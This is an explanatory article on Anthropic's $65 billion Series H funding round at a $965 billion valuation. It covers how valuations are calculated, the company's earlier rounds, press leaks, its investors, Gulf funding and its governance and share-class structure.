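# Anthropic's $65 billion Series H at a $965 billion valuation (May 2026)

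## Background: how private funding rounds work and where Anthropic stood

Anthropic is a San Francisco company that makes Claude, an AI model that people and businesses use for writing, analysis and programming. On 28 May 2026 it announced that it had raised $65 billion from private investors in its Series H round, at a valuation of $965 billion (Anthropic, 2026). The investment firms Altimeter Capital, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia Capital led the round. The total included $15 billion that hyperscalers (companies that run very large cloud data centres) had already promised, $5 billion of it from Amazon. The memory chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also took part. Anthropic said that its run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion earlier that month, and that it expected to spend the money on safety research, computing capacity, and its products and partnerships. The new valuation put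 it above its rival OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which investors had valued at $852 billion earlier in the year, as Quartz reported.

Almost all of this information came from Anthropic itself. Its law firm, Orrick, confirmed the next day in *Anthropic Raises $65B Series H at $965B Post-Money Valuation* (2026) that the round was complete.

### What investors buy in a round

A company that needs more money than it earns can sell new shares to a limited group of investors without listing on a stock exchange. Each sale is called a round, and companies usually letter their rounds in order, starting with Series A. The letter doesn't indicate how large the round is. One or more lead investors negotiate the price and terms with the company, and other investors usually buy on the same terms. Because the shares rarely trade afterwards, the price tends to stand until the next round, even if the business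 changes a great deal.

The investors normally get preferred stock, which carries rights that ordinary shares (common stock) lack. These rights typically include getting their money back first if someone buys the company or it closes down. If the Series H investors held such a right and a buyer later took over Anthropic for $500 billion, they could reclaim their full $65 billion, leaving less for the other shareholders. Without that right, their stake would be worth only about $34 billion at that price. The protection usually ends when a company goes public, because preferred stock then converts into common stock.

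Some investors instead put their money in through a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares on terms fixed in advance. For example, a $1 billion note that converts at $20 a share becomes 50 million shares. If a later round sets the price at $100 a share, those shares are worth $5 billion. The lender gains $4 billion, and the company may have to book that amount as a loss, even though it has paid out no cash.

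Anthropic's accounts contain a very large example of this. Its October 2026 prospectus shows a loss of about $80 billion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), says the loss arose because the rising share price forced Anthropic to revalue its notes, which have now effectively become shares. Reading the $80 billion as money spent would give a badly mistaken view of the business.

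### How $65 billion becomes $965 billion

A pre-money valuation is the value put on a company before the new investment goes in, and a post-money valuation is the value after it. The difference between them is the new money:

$965 billion − $65 billion = $900 billion

So the Series H investors agreed that Anthropic was worth $900 billion as it stood, and their $65 billion brought the total to $965 billion. If every dollar in the round paid the same price, the new investors together own

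$65 billion ÷ $965 billion ≈ 6.7%

of the company. Dividing by the pre-money figure gives 7.2%, which is a common slip. The new shares are part of the company once they exist, so they belong in the total.

The 6.7% figure assumes that all investors paid the same price per share, but Anthropic did not disclose the share price at which the hyperscalers invested their $15 billion. If some of the $65 billion came in through old notes that convert at a lower price, that money bought more shares than it would have at the new price, and the investors' stake is larger than 6.7%.

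Strebulaev and Vasconcelos, in *Why Private VC-Backed Cos. Need A New Valuation Method*, define the post-money valuation as the share price of the latest round multiplied by the number of fully diluted shares. Nobody appraises the whole company to arrive at it. Anthropic published neither number in May, so the share count and price in this example are invented. If the company had 9 billion shares before the round and sold new ones at $100 each, its pre-money valuation would be $900 billion. The $65 billion would buy 650 million new shares, bringing the total to 9.65 billion shares and the post-money valuation to $965 billion.

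The fully diluted share count in that definition includes existing shares and those that could be created through options, employee awards and convertible notes. If 1.5 billion of the invented 9.65 billion shares had not yet been issued, counting only existing shares would give 8.15 billion shares and a valuation of $815 billion. That is $150 billion lower for the same business at the same price per share. Anyone comparing two companies' valuations therefore needs to know that both use the same kind of count.

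Once a company is public, outsiders can do this calculation with real numbers. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each when it listed on Nasdaq in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) cites an Axios figure of about $1.5 trillion for the fully diluted valuation at that price. Dividing the valuation by the share price gives roughly 18 billion shares.

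The round could bring at most $65 billion into Anthropic, in exchange for 6.7% of the company. The other $900 billion of the $965 billion valuation comes from applying the price of that 6.7% to the 93.3% that nobody bought in the round, so it is not money that anyone holds. An employee who owned 0.1% of the company had a stake worth $965 million on paper that day, but could not spend it as cash. If many holders had tried to sell at once, they would probably have had to accept a lower price.

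Preferred stock is also a reason for caution. Multiplying the newest price by every share treats common shares as if they carried the same rights as the newest preferred shares. In *Squaring venture capital valuations with reality*, Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) measured the effect for 135 American "unicorns", private companies with reported valuations above $1 billion, by reading the share terms in their legal filings and valuing each class of share separately. The reported valuations were on average 48% above fair value, and in 14 companies they were more than 100% above it.

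The protections behind that gap vary widely among companies. In an earlier draft, Gornall and Strebulaev (2019) found that 30% of the unicorns gave their recent investors a claim ahead of all other investors, 24% let them veto a listing at a low price, and 15% guaranteed them a return at the listing. Common shares had none of these rights, and the headline price overvalued them by 56%. Of the 135 companies, 65 were worth less than $1 billion once the terms were taken into account.

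Anthropic's $965 billion post-money valuation is more likely to overstate the total worth of its shares than to understate it, but cutting it by a third would be a mistake. The study's sample consists of much smaller companies from before 2020, and the size of the correction depends on terms that Anthropic left out of its announcement. A company with plenty of willing investors also has less reason to grant them generous protections. Guarantees against a low listing price would have paid out little anyway, because the November valuation was far above May's.

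People often cite run-rate revenue when they argue about whether such a price is reasonable. It is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year, for instance one month's sales times twelve. In a fast-growing company, it is much higher than revenue over the past twelve months. Outsiders could not check Anthropic's figure until the company published audited accounts in October 2026.

### Anthropic before the Series H

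Dario Amodei, the chief executive, founded Anthropic in 2021 with colleagues who had also worked at OpenAI. His sister Daniela Amodei is its president. The company is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a legal form that changes what directors owe to shareholders. According to the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic filed before its listing, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Series H investors were therefore buying into a company whose directors may lawfully pass up profit and where a trust with no financial stake was to choose most of the board.

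Anthropic had little profit to give up at first. Anthropic (2021) announced its Series A on 28 May 2021, exactly five years before the Series H. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led the round, and Dario Amodei said the company expected to focus on research for the time being. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the Series B on 29 April 2022 (SiliconANGLE, *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding*, 2022). By then Anthropic had about 40 staff and still described its work as research into making AI systems safer and easier to steer.

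Anthropic released Claude to the public in March 2023 and began to cite products as a reason for raising money. Spark Capital led the $450 million Series C, Google also invested, and Anthropic said it would use part of the money to expand its products. Orrick's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Research* (2023) dates the round to 5 June 2023 or earlier.

The largest rounds start in 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research* (2025) reported the $3.5 billion Series E on 3 March. Anthropic announced a $13 billion Series F that September (Anthropic, 2025) and a $30 billion Series G in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The table below uses the amounts and valuations that the company announced. Its last column divides the amount by the valuation, again assuming that all investors paid the same price. The table leaves out the Series D.

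| Round | Date | Amount raised | Post-money valuation | Slice of the company sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series A | 28 May 2021 | $124 million | not announced | – |
| Series B | 29 April 2022 | $580 million | not announced | – |
| Series C | by 5 June 2023 | $450 million | not announced | – |
| Series E | 3 March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | 5.7% |
| Series F | 2 September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
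| Series G | 12 February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |

The six rounds add up to about $47.7 billion, less than the Series H alone. Some of Anthropic's largest backers also invested outside the lettered rounds. SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon's investment had reached $8 billion by the time of the Series E, and that Google had put in another $1 billion less than two months before that round. The two categories overlap, because the Series G total included part of an investment that Microsoft and the chip designer Nvidia had already announced, and the Series H total would similarly include the hyperscalers' $15 billion.

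Anthropic sold a similar share of itself in each round (last column), and the Series H's 6.7% is in the middle of the range. It raised so much more each time because its price had gone up, not because it sold a larger share. Existing shareholders did well from this. Someone who owned 1% of Anthropic just before the Series E, and neither bought nor sold shares afterward, would have held about 0.75% after the Series H. (The true figure is lower, since the company also issued shares to staff and noteholders.) On paper, that stake was worth $7.3 billion, up from $580 million before the Series E.

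Anthropic attributed its rising valuation to sales growth. Its run-rate revenue was about $1 billion at the start of 2025, more than $5 billion that August and $14 billion in February 2026. A good part of the growth came from Claude Code, a programming tool released to the public in May 2025, which had a run rate of over $2.5 billion nine months later. These were the company's own figures, published without audited accounts. If they are right, run-rate revenue nearly tripled between the Series F and the Series G, while the valuation only doubled.

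Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) ranked the Series G among the largest private funding rounds in tech history. It remained Anthropic's largest round for fifteen weeks. Quartz put the rise in valuation from February to May at almost two and a half times, but both figures are post-money, so part of the increase is the new $65 billion. For an investor who bought in February, the fairer comparison is between the Series G's post-money valuation of $380 billion and the Series H's pre-money valuation of $900 billion. That is a gain of a little under 2.4 times, or somewhat less if Anthropic issued other shares in the meantime. The increase from the Series E to the Series F, measured the same way, was larger, at nearly 2.8 times, but took six months.

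## How a $30 billion plan became a $65 billion round

Before Anthropic announced the Series H on 28 May, most public information about it came from unnamed sources in news reports. The main reports put the round at $30 billion to $50 billion. The gap between those figures and the announced $65 billion is smaller than it looks, because the totals covered different things.

### The reports, from April to 28 May

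Investors made the first approach. By mid-April, two months after the Series G, several had offered Anthropic money at a valuation of about $800 billion or more, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Draws Investor Offers at Over $800 Billion Value* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter. The proposed valuation was more than double February's pre-money valuation of $350 billion, but Anthropic had so far resisted the offers.

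By the end of the month, investors were offering valuations above $900 billion. Ghaffary, Mascarenhas and Ludlow, in *Anthropic weighs funding offers at over $900 billion valuation, tops OpenAI*, reported for Bloomberg that the company was considering these offers but had accepted none. Their unnamed sources said the process was at a very early stage. In late April, though, Anthropic gave investors 48 hours to submit the size of their offers, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Inside the fraud-ripe feeding frenzy to snag Anthropic shares*, who talked to brokers, investors and founders for Fortune.

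On 12 May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic in Talks to Raise $30 Billion at $900 Billion Value* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said Anthropic was in early talks to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of more than $900 billion, not counting the new money. There was no term sheet yet (the short document in which a company and its lead investors set the price and main terms), but one person expected the deal to close by the end of the month. The New York Times reported the same day that the round could be $30 billion to $50 billion at a valuation of up to $950 billion, according to tbreak's *Anthropic reportedly seeks funding round that could hit $950 billion valuation*. The Times got its figures from people involved in the discussions, and Hoodline (2026), a Bay Area news site, described the $950 billion as post-money.

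On 14 May the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the deal, reported that Anthropic had agreed terms to raise $30 billion at a pre-money valuation of $900 billion. According to Quartz's account of the report, four firms would lead the round and Anthropic was still looking for investors for the rest.

About 22 May, *Anthropic to close over US$30 bil round as soon as next week*, by Mascarenhas, Torrence and Ghaffary of Bloomberg, reported that investors had promised more than the $30 billion Anthropic was seeking. Its sources, also unnamed, warned that the terms could still change. Six days later, Anthropic announced a $65 billion round.

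### Where the other $35 billion came from

Hyperscalers had already promised $15 billion of the $65 billion. Ghaffary and colleagues had reported in April that Google was investing $10 billion and Amazon $5 billion, which matches that total, although Anthropic named only Amazon's part. At most $50 billion was new, $20 billion more than the $30 billion target.

The figure leaked before the Series G in February was also closer to a minimum. A week before that round, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) cited one person as saying it could bring in more than $20 billion. Anthropic then announced $30 billion, including some of the earlier money from Microsoft and Nvidia.

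Some outlets reported the valuation before the investment and others the valuation after it. The table shows both, with the missing figure calculated by adding or subtracting the money raised.

| Report | Amount | Pre-money | Post-money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg, 12 May | at least $30 billion | more than $900 billion | more than $930 billion |
| New York Times, 12 May | $30–50 billion | $900 billion, if it raised $50 billion | up to $950 billion |
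| Financial Times, 14 May | $30 billion | $900 billion | $930 billion |
| Anthropic, 28 May | $65 billion | $900 billion | $965 billion |

The top of the range reported by the New York Times was a $50 billion round at a $950 billion post-money valuation. The round size and valuation Anthropic announced were each $15 billion higher, which equals the hyperscalers' investment.

Even the $50 billion may not all have been new cash. Forge, a broker of private company shares, lists four classes of Series H stock on its *Anthropic stock* page, totaling $65 billion. Buyers paid $589.01 a share for two of the classes, which total $59.5 billion. The other two, at $20.93 and $50.48 a share, total $5.5 billion.

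Investors wouldn't get a discount of more than 90% in a round this popular, so the cheap shares are probably old convertible notes converting to stock at prices set years ago. Forge lists a class at $20.93 in every lettered round since the Series E, and one at $50.48 in an Amazon investment of November 2024. If the shares did come from notes, Anthropic had received the $5.5 billion long before May. The new money would then be about $44.5 billion, unless the notes were somehow part of the hyperscalers' $15 billion. Either way, it was well above $30 billion.

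These notes also change the answer to how much of the company the round's investors own. The $5.5 billion bought about 163 million shares, while the $59.5 billion bought only 101 million. At $589.01 each, all 264 million shares come to about 16% of $965 billion, far above the 6.7% that a single price would give. The noteholders' shares would be worth $96 billion, a gain of about $91 billion. That is similar in size to the roughly $80 billion loss in Anthropic's prospectus, which Mowshowitz traced to the revaluation of its notes, so the two sources fit together reasonably well. (Dividing $965 billion by $589.01 gives 1.64 billion shares, against roughly 18 billion at the listing in November. Anthropic almost certainly split its stock in between.)

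### More shares or a higher price?

Between 12 May and 28 May, the size of the round grew while the pre-money valuation stayed at around $900 billion. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic responded to strong demand by selling more shares rather than raising the price per share.

This applies only to May. Demand had already pushed the valuation from $350 billion in February to about $800 billion in mid-April and over $900 billion two weeks later. According to Forge, shares sold for $589.01 in the Series H, about 2.3 times the Series G price of $259.14. Most or all of that increase came before the formal talks began.

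The larger round diluted existing shareholders more. If all buyers paid the same price, raising $30 billion at $900 billion would have diluted them by 3.2%, and raising $50 billion diluted them by 5.3%. To raise $50 billion with only 3.2% dilution, Anthropic would have needed a post-money valuation of $1.55 trillion. It may have preferred not to try because the lead investors had agreed to a price by mid-May, and a higher one would have meant negotiating with them again. Anthropic could let in more buyers at the agreed price without doing so.

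This reading could still be wrong. "More than $900 billion" is a loose phrase, and if the people who used it meant $930 billion, the price fell as the round grew. The mid-May term sheet would settle this. Anthropic could also have cut the price without changing the headline valuation, by giving the later investors better protections. But Forge lists the same basic rights for the Series H as for the Series G. Investors can get back what they paid, once, or convert to common stock, and unpaid dividends don't build up.

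It is also unclear what share price the hyperscalers paid. Mascarenhas and colleagues reported that Google and Amazon were investing at February's $350 billion valuation. If so, their $15 billion bought shares worth about $34 billion at the May price, and the rest of the company was worth about $881 billion before the round rather than $900 billion, a difference of only 2%. That report is hard to reconcile with Forge's list, which has no Series H class at February's share price.

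A more serious problem is that Anthropic may have wanted $50 billion from the start. Bloomberg's sources said "at least" $30 billion, and the New York Times reported the $50 billion figure the same day, before there was a term sheet. If so, demand let the company reach the top of its range but didn't change the plan. But Mascarenhas and colleagues were still describing $30 billion as the target on 22 May. Anthropic probably set out to raise $30 billion and left itself room to take more, but only its internal papers from April could confirm that.

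### How strong was the demand?

Anthropic had accepted no offers at the end of April, but by 28 May it had a finished deal. Quartz, citing the Financial Times, reported that chief financial officer Krishna Rao had been talking to potential investors for only two weeks when the four lead firms agreed to terms.

The 48-hour deadline was unusual too. Clara Vydyanath, who has worked in private-share trading since 2018, told Garfinkle that companies normally place most of a round privately before the wider market hears about it. She had never seen a company openly invite bids like this. A company worried about finding enough buyers would probably not set such a short deadline, because it gives investors an easy reason to stay out.

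Estimates of the total demand are much less reliable. One unnamed insider told Garfinkle that ten money managers had received requests for a combined $200 billion of Anthropic shares, and guessed that there might be as much as $1 trillion of demand for $30 billion to $50 billion of stock. Someone who asks three managers for the same shares may be counted three times, and buyers who expect to get only part of their order have a reason to ask for more than they want. Garfinkle cautioned that nobody can measure this market properly. The $200 billion count is more useful because it leaves a lot of room for error. If three quarters of it were duplicate or inflated requests, the remaining $50 billion would still have covered all the new money.

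People who could not get into the round tried to buy shares second-hand, often through special purpose vehicles, companies that pool investors' money to hold a block of stock. Anthropic said it did not allow these. Some buyers still faced several layers of high fees, which sellers can charge only when buyers have few other ways to invest. In one case the insider described, the fees were a one-time 20% plus 2% a year, or about $30,000 on a $100,000 investment held for five years.

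Unnamed investors told Silicon Canals that the round was oversubscribed, meaning investors asked for more shares than were on offer. They said existing shareholders had wanted larger pro-rata allocations than they could get. A pro-rata allocation lets a shareholder buy enough new stock to keep the same percentage of the company, so an owner of 1% could buy $500 million of a $50 billion sale. If every shareholder did this, no shares would be left for new investors. A shortage of pro-rata shares is therefore fairly weak evidence of exceptional demand, and the claim comes from people with a stake in the company.

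Anthropic's employees had money at stake and knew the business, so their behaviour is more informative. In February the company was preparing a tender offer, in which outside investors buy shares from staff at a set price. The money goes to the employees, so it is not part of the $65 billion. Investors had $6 billion ready, but *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target* (Drecksler, 2026) reported in April that employees had sold less than expected. Some investors got all the shares they had asked for, while others could spend only part of their money.

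Drecksler attributed the shortfall to optimism among staff before a stock-market listing. The price was probably another reason. The tender offer used February's valuation of $350 billion, when Anthropic's run-rate revenue was $14 billion. By April it was above $30 billion, so the offer was based on a much smaller business, and many employees would have held on without being especially optimistic. Those who did gained on paper. By Forge's share prices, stock worth $1 million at the Series G price was worth about $2.3 million at the Series H price. The extent of the reluctance is unclear, because Drecksler gave no figure for the amount sold, and the $6 billion was what investors hoped to buy, not what employees had agreed to sell.

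### Which leaks proved right

The Financial Times was the most accurate on price. Its $900 billion pre-money valuation matches the announcement, and it named the four lead firms correctly two weeks early. The New York Times was the most accurate on size, with an upper limit that equals the new money excluding the hyperscalers' share. Bloomberg was right about timing on 12 May, when its source expected the round to close by the end of the month. Ten days later it correctly reported commitments above $30 billion, but gave readers little idea that the final figure for new money could be $20 billion higher.

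All three outlets reported $900 billion, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems, because they all relied on unnamed people close to the deal, possibly the same people. Investors and the company both stood to gain from a high number in the press, although this one proved accurate.

The clearest miss was the statement, in Quartz's summary of the Financial Times report, that Big Tech companies were not expected to take part. Anthropic's total included $15 billion from hyperscalers. The sources may have meant only that these companies would make no new commitments, which is consistent with the announcement. Mascarenhas and colleagues said more cautiously that it was unclear whether Google and Amazon would join. They also reported that the venture firms General Catalyst and Founders Fund planned to invest. Anthropic named General Catalyst among its significant investors but not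 Founders Fund, which may have dropped out or invested too little to be listed.

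## The investment firms and what their money bought

Anthropic named 28 investment firms in its Series H announcement. Four led the round, six co-led it, and Anthropic described the other eighteen as significant investors. T. Rowe Price counts twice because two of its branches bought shares separately. Co-leads usually take a large block of shares on the terms the leads agreed to. Anthropic did not say how much any of the 28 paid.

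The table sorts them by tier and by kind. The boundaries are loose, because several of these firms invest in more than one way.

| Kind of investor | Leads | Co-leads | Other significant investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture and growth firms | Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital | ICONIQ | DST Global, General Catalyst, Insight Partners, Lightspeed, NTTVC |
| Hedge funds and crossover funds | Altimeter, Dragoneer | Coatue, D1, XN | D.E. Shaw Ventures, Situational Awareness LP |
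| Mutual-fund managers | – | Capital Group | Baillie Gifford, Fidelity, T. Rowe Price (two branches) |
| Private-equity firms | – | – | Blackstone, Brookfield |
| State-backed funds | – | GIC | MGX, Temasek |
| Others | – | – | AMP PBC, Jane Street, NX1 Capital |

### Why they bought so close to a listing

Venture capital firms such as Sequoia and Greenoaks usually buy into young companies, where a small sum can grow a hundredfold. That was out of reach at $965 billion, since even a tenfold gain would require Anthropic to be worth almost $10 trillion. But a firm that bought in May could expect to be able to sell sooner than with a young company, and with less risk of losing everything. Some firms were also adding to older stakes. Neil Mehta of Greenoaks said in the announcement that his firm was deepening its partnership with Anthropic.

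Crossover funds hold both private and listed shares, so they don't have to sell when a company goes public. Banks ration the shares in a popular IPO, and a fund that wants a billion dollars' worth may get only a fraction of that. In the last private round, the fund can buy a large block at a price it knows in advance.

Mutual-fund managers invest the savings of millions of people, who can take their money out on any business day. US rules therefore limit a mutual fund to 15% of its assets in holdings it can't sell quickly. Shares in a company that is about to list use up that allowance only for a short time. These managers also worry about missing out, because their customers compare them with a stock index, and a company worth a trillion dollars could soon make up a sizeable part of one. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts Backers in Focus as Key Terms Remain Open* (2026),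 Fidelity took part in every round from Series E to Series H, while the valuation rose almost sixteenfold.

Private-equity firms normally buy whole companies, so a small stake without control is unusual for them. But Blackstone and Brookfield both own data centres and already had large investments that depended on demand for AI computing. State-backed funds have very large sums to invest and face little risk of sudden withdrawals, so they can keep their shares when the price falls. GIC manages Singapore's foreign reserves, Temasek is an investment company owned by Singapore's government, and MGX is an Abu Dhabi fund that specialises in AI.

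Fifteen of the 28 firms were on the list of investors that Anthropic published for its Series F in September 2025, when its valuation was less than a fifth as high. Altimeter was the only one of the four leads on that list. Repeat buying is a mildly good sign, since existing investors tend to see more of a company's results than newcomers do. But the new price also raised the reported value of their earlier stakes, which gave them a reason to be less concerned about paying it.

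### How little the public figures explain

The only amount in public for any of these firms comes from the Financial Times report of 14 May. Its unnamed sources expected each of the four leads to contribute at least $2 billion, as Quartz relayed. That makes at least

4 × $2 billion = $8 billion

or 16% of the $50 billion that did not come from hyperscalers. Up to $42 billion is left. Spread evenly over the other 24 named firms, that would be $1.75 billion each, nearly as much as the reported minimum for a lead. Third-tier investors rarely put in almost as much as the leads, so the leads probably paid well over $2 billion, or else firms that Anthropic did not name (and the memory-chip makers, which it did) supplied a large part of the money. The figure also dates from a time when the target was $30 billion, and the leads may have raised their contributions as the round grew.

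Forge narrows this down only slightly. H-1, the largest class of Series H stock on its page, raised $41.29 billion at the full price, but its key investors include Amazon as well as Altimeter, Baillie Gifford and Brookfield.

The prospectus was unlikely to settle the matter, because US rules require a company to name the holders of more than 5% of a class of its voting stock. At May's valuation, 5% of all Anthropic's shares cost about $48 billion, close to all the new money, whereas $2 billion bought about 0.2%. Better information should come in mid-February 2027. Large investment managers have to report their US-listed shares within 45 days of the end of each quarter, and 31 December is the first quarter-end since Anthropic listed. Those reports will show how many shares a firm holds, but not in which round it bought them.

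Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each of the seven co-founders owns about 240 million shares, according to the filing. He also reports that Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own charitable fund. That implies a total of about 17 billion shares, so the seven founders together own roughly 10%.

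### Owning shares in both rivals

Three of the four lead investors had ties to OpenAI, according to the Financial Times report that Quartz summarised. Dragoneer had put nearly $3 billion into OpenAI in 2025, more than the reported minimum for its Anthropic investment. Sequoia had been an OpenAI shareholder since 2021. Altimeter had a looser reported tie through its founder, Brad Gerstner, who had promoted OpenAI in public and had its chief executive, Sam Altman, on his podcast. The report mentioned no such tie for Greenoaks.

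Venture firms traditionally avoided backing direct competitors. An early investor might own a fifth of a start-up and sit on its board, where it would see product plans and hiring targets that could help a rival. Founders didn't want that investor advising a competitor too.

The custom against backing rivals makes less sense when $2 billion buys 0.2% of a company and no board seat. An investor that size has little influence over strategy, so it has less to gain from backing only one company. By owning shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI, it can bet on demand for AI without guessing which will do better. Anthropic also could not easily turn away OpenAI's investors, because few firms can invest billions of dollars and many of those had already invested in OpenAI. Some conflict of interest remains, since a lead investor in a private round can normally study the company's unpublished accounts.

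The overlap also limits what anyone can infer about the two companies from the price. Dragoneer and Sequoia invested in Anthropic at a higher valuation than OpenAI's most recent one. To do that, they only had to believe that both companies were worth owning, not that Anthropic would beat OpenAI.

### The dispute over Gulf money

The argument over investments like MGX's started before the Series H. In July 2025 Wired published a message in which Dario Amodei told staff that Anthropic would seek investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He conceded that this would probably enrich dictators and wrote that he was not thrilled about it. The message was awkward because Amodei had argued publicly that democracies should stay ahead of authoritarian governments in AI. Two months later Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, the Qatar Investment Authority, was among the significant investors in the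 Series F. Anthropic did not name the fund as an investor in the Series H.

Amodei's defence was mainly practical. The Gulf states had $100 billion or more to invest, he wrote, and without access to that money Anthropic would find it much harder to keep up with its competitors. He was prepared to sell shares to these governments, but not to give them power over the technology, for instance by building large data centres there. He also admitted that an investor that might fund the next round has some influence even without formal rights, because the company will not want to upset it.

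The risk of MGX influencing Anthropic depends on how badly the company needs its money. MGX was one of eighteen firms in the third tier, and investors wanted far more shares than were available, so Anthropic could probably have replaced it within days. That makes the risk look small, but it also weakens Anthropic's original excuse that it had to accept such money. Singapore's GIC and Temasek are also state-backed, but Amodei's message was about the Gulf.

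### Votes before and after the listing

The Series H firms put in tens of billions of dollars and got very little say in how the company is run. Before the listing, Anthropic's board had seven seats. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) worked out from the charter that all the holders of voting preferred stock together elected one director. That director was Yasmin Razavi. Common shareholders elected two, Dario and Daniela Amodei, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elected four. The charter gave the preferred holders' director only one special power. If Anthropic issued certain kinds of new stock without that director's approval, the preferred holders got some protection against dilution of their stakes.

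The trust has up to five members, none of whom has a financial interest in the company. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as a way to keep the board's decisions in line with the company's mission. The current members are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; the national security specialist Richard Fontaine; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat is empty. Members serve one-year terms, and the sitting members choose new members.

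The listing took away the investors' own board seat. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the public, earlier investors, founders | one per share, at most 49.9% in total | yes |
| E | employees other than the founders | on a few matters only | no |
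| F | a company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of general votes | no |
| N | mainly strategic business partners | none, unless the law requires it | yes |
| T | the Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | elects a majority of directors | no |

The trust still fills four of the seven board seats. Class A and Class F holders vote together on the other three, but the founders have 50.1% of that vote, so they would win even if every Class A holder opposed their candidate. In a passage of the filing that Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic tells Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

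A majority of the seven founders controls the Class F share, so four people can settle most shareholder votes. If they can't reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. Founders can sell or give away some stock without reducing their 50.1% of the vote. But a founder must leave the group if they sell too much, quit, or the others remove them for cause, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a republished Reuters story. The founders' extra votes end once the group has had fewer than three members for 90 days.

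Suppliers have even less say than the public. Amazon and Google hold Class N stock, as do the chip and cloud companies that bought about 313 million Class N shares alongside the IPO. These shares carry no vote until the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Rijo (2026) found in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the contracts Anthropic filed also cap Amazon's stake at 12%. These limits keep companies that sell Anthropic computing capacity from using their shares to influence how much it buys.

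### Does the structure protect the mission?

Anthropic's founders say that some decisions good for humanity will cost shareholders money, and that shareholders with enough votes would block them. The company can cite some decisions of this kind. It gave only a limited group access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and says it passed up image and video generators to save computing capacity for research and safety. Both choices came before the founders had their special share, so they are better evidence about the founders than about the voting structure. The structure matters more if Anthropic runs into trouble as a listed company, when activist investors may buy shares and demand changes, or a larger company may try to take it over. Neither can succeed while the founders and the trust oppose it.

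The board will still be protected against takeovers after the founders' share is gone. It will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters story. An outsider would need at least two annual elections to replace most of the directors.

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard think such arrangements are dangerous for investors and may not help the mission either. Their paper, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), found three companies that took investors' money and let self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. At Ben & Jerry's, an ice cream maker then owned by Unilever, independent directors decided in 2021 to stop sales in Israel. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the fight that followed. It then gave the Israeli licensee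 what it needed to keep selling the ice cream there permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. At OpenAI, the directors fired Altman in 2023 and nearly destroyed the company. He was back within days, most of the directors left, and many of the staff most concerned about safety later left too.

Two failures are limited evidence, and Fried and Reiter acknowledged that the Ben & Jerry's arrangement worked tolerably for about twenty years. They considered Anthropic safer for investors because a large enough majority of its stockholders could dismiss the trust, a power they called a kill switch. The trust's legal designers wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the required majority would grow over time.

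People worried about AI safety disliked the same provision. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that a trust that stockholders can override may never do anything they oppose, and complained that the details were secret. Anthropic filed the trust agreement with its prospectus in October 2026, five months after the Series H, so investors relying on public documents could not have read it before buying shares.

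Fried and Reiter published their paper on 3 May, before the founders' special share became public. That share changes the argument a good deal. Mowshowitz, who read the full prospectus, concluded that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. So in practice, the people best placed to use the kill switch now work at Anthropic. A guardian who overreached, as Unilever thought the Ben & Jerry's directors had, would still face a check. But if the founders themselves made a costly mistake, outside investors would not have enough votes to stop them.

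That probably shouldn't have bothered the Series H firms much. A holder of 0.2% has almost no influence under any voting system, and can sell its shares after the listing if it dislikes what the founders do. The record of other companies is also mildly reassuring. Jay Ritter, a finance professor whose data Lichtenberg cites, compared technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with similar stocks for three years after each listing. Those with more than one class of stock did about 19 percentage points better, while those with a single class did 2.4 points worse. But founders of promising companies can more easily insist on extra votes, so the votes may have had nothing to do with the returns. Few of those founders had promised to put anything ahead of profit, either. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which would leave them with only about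 2% of the company between them, so a fall in the share price would cost them less than it would now.

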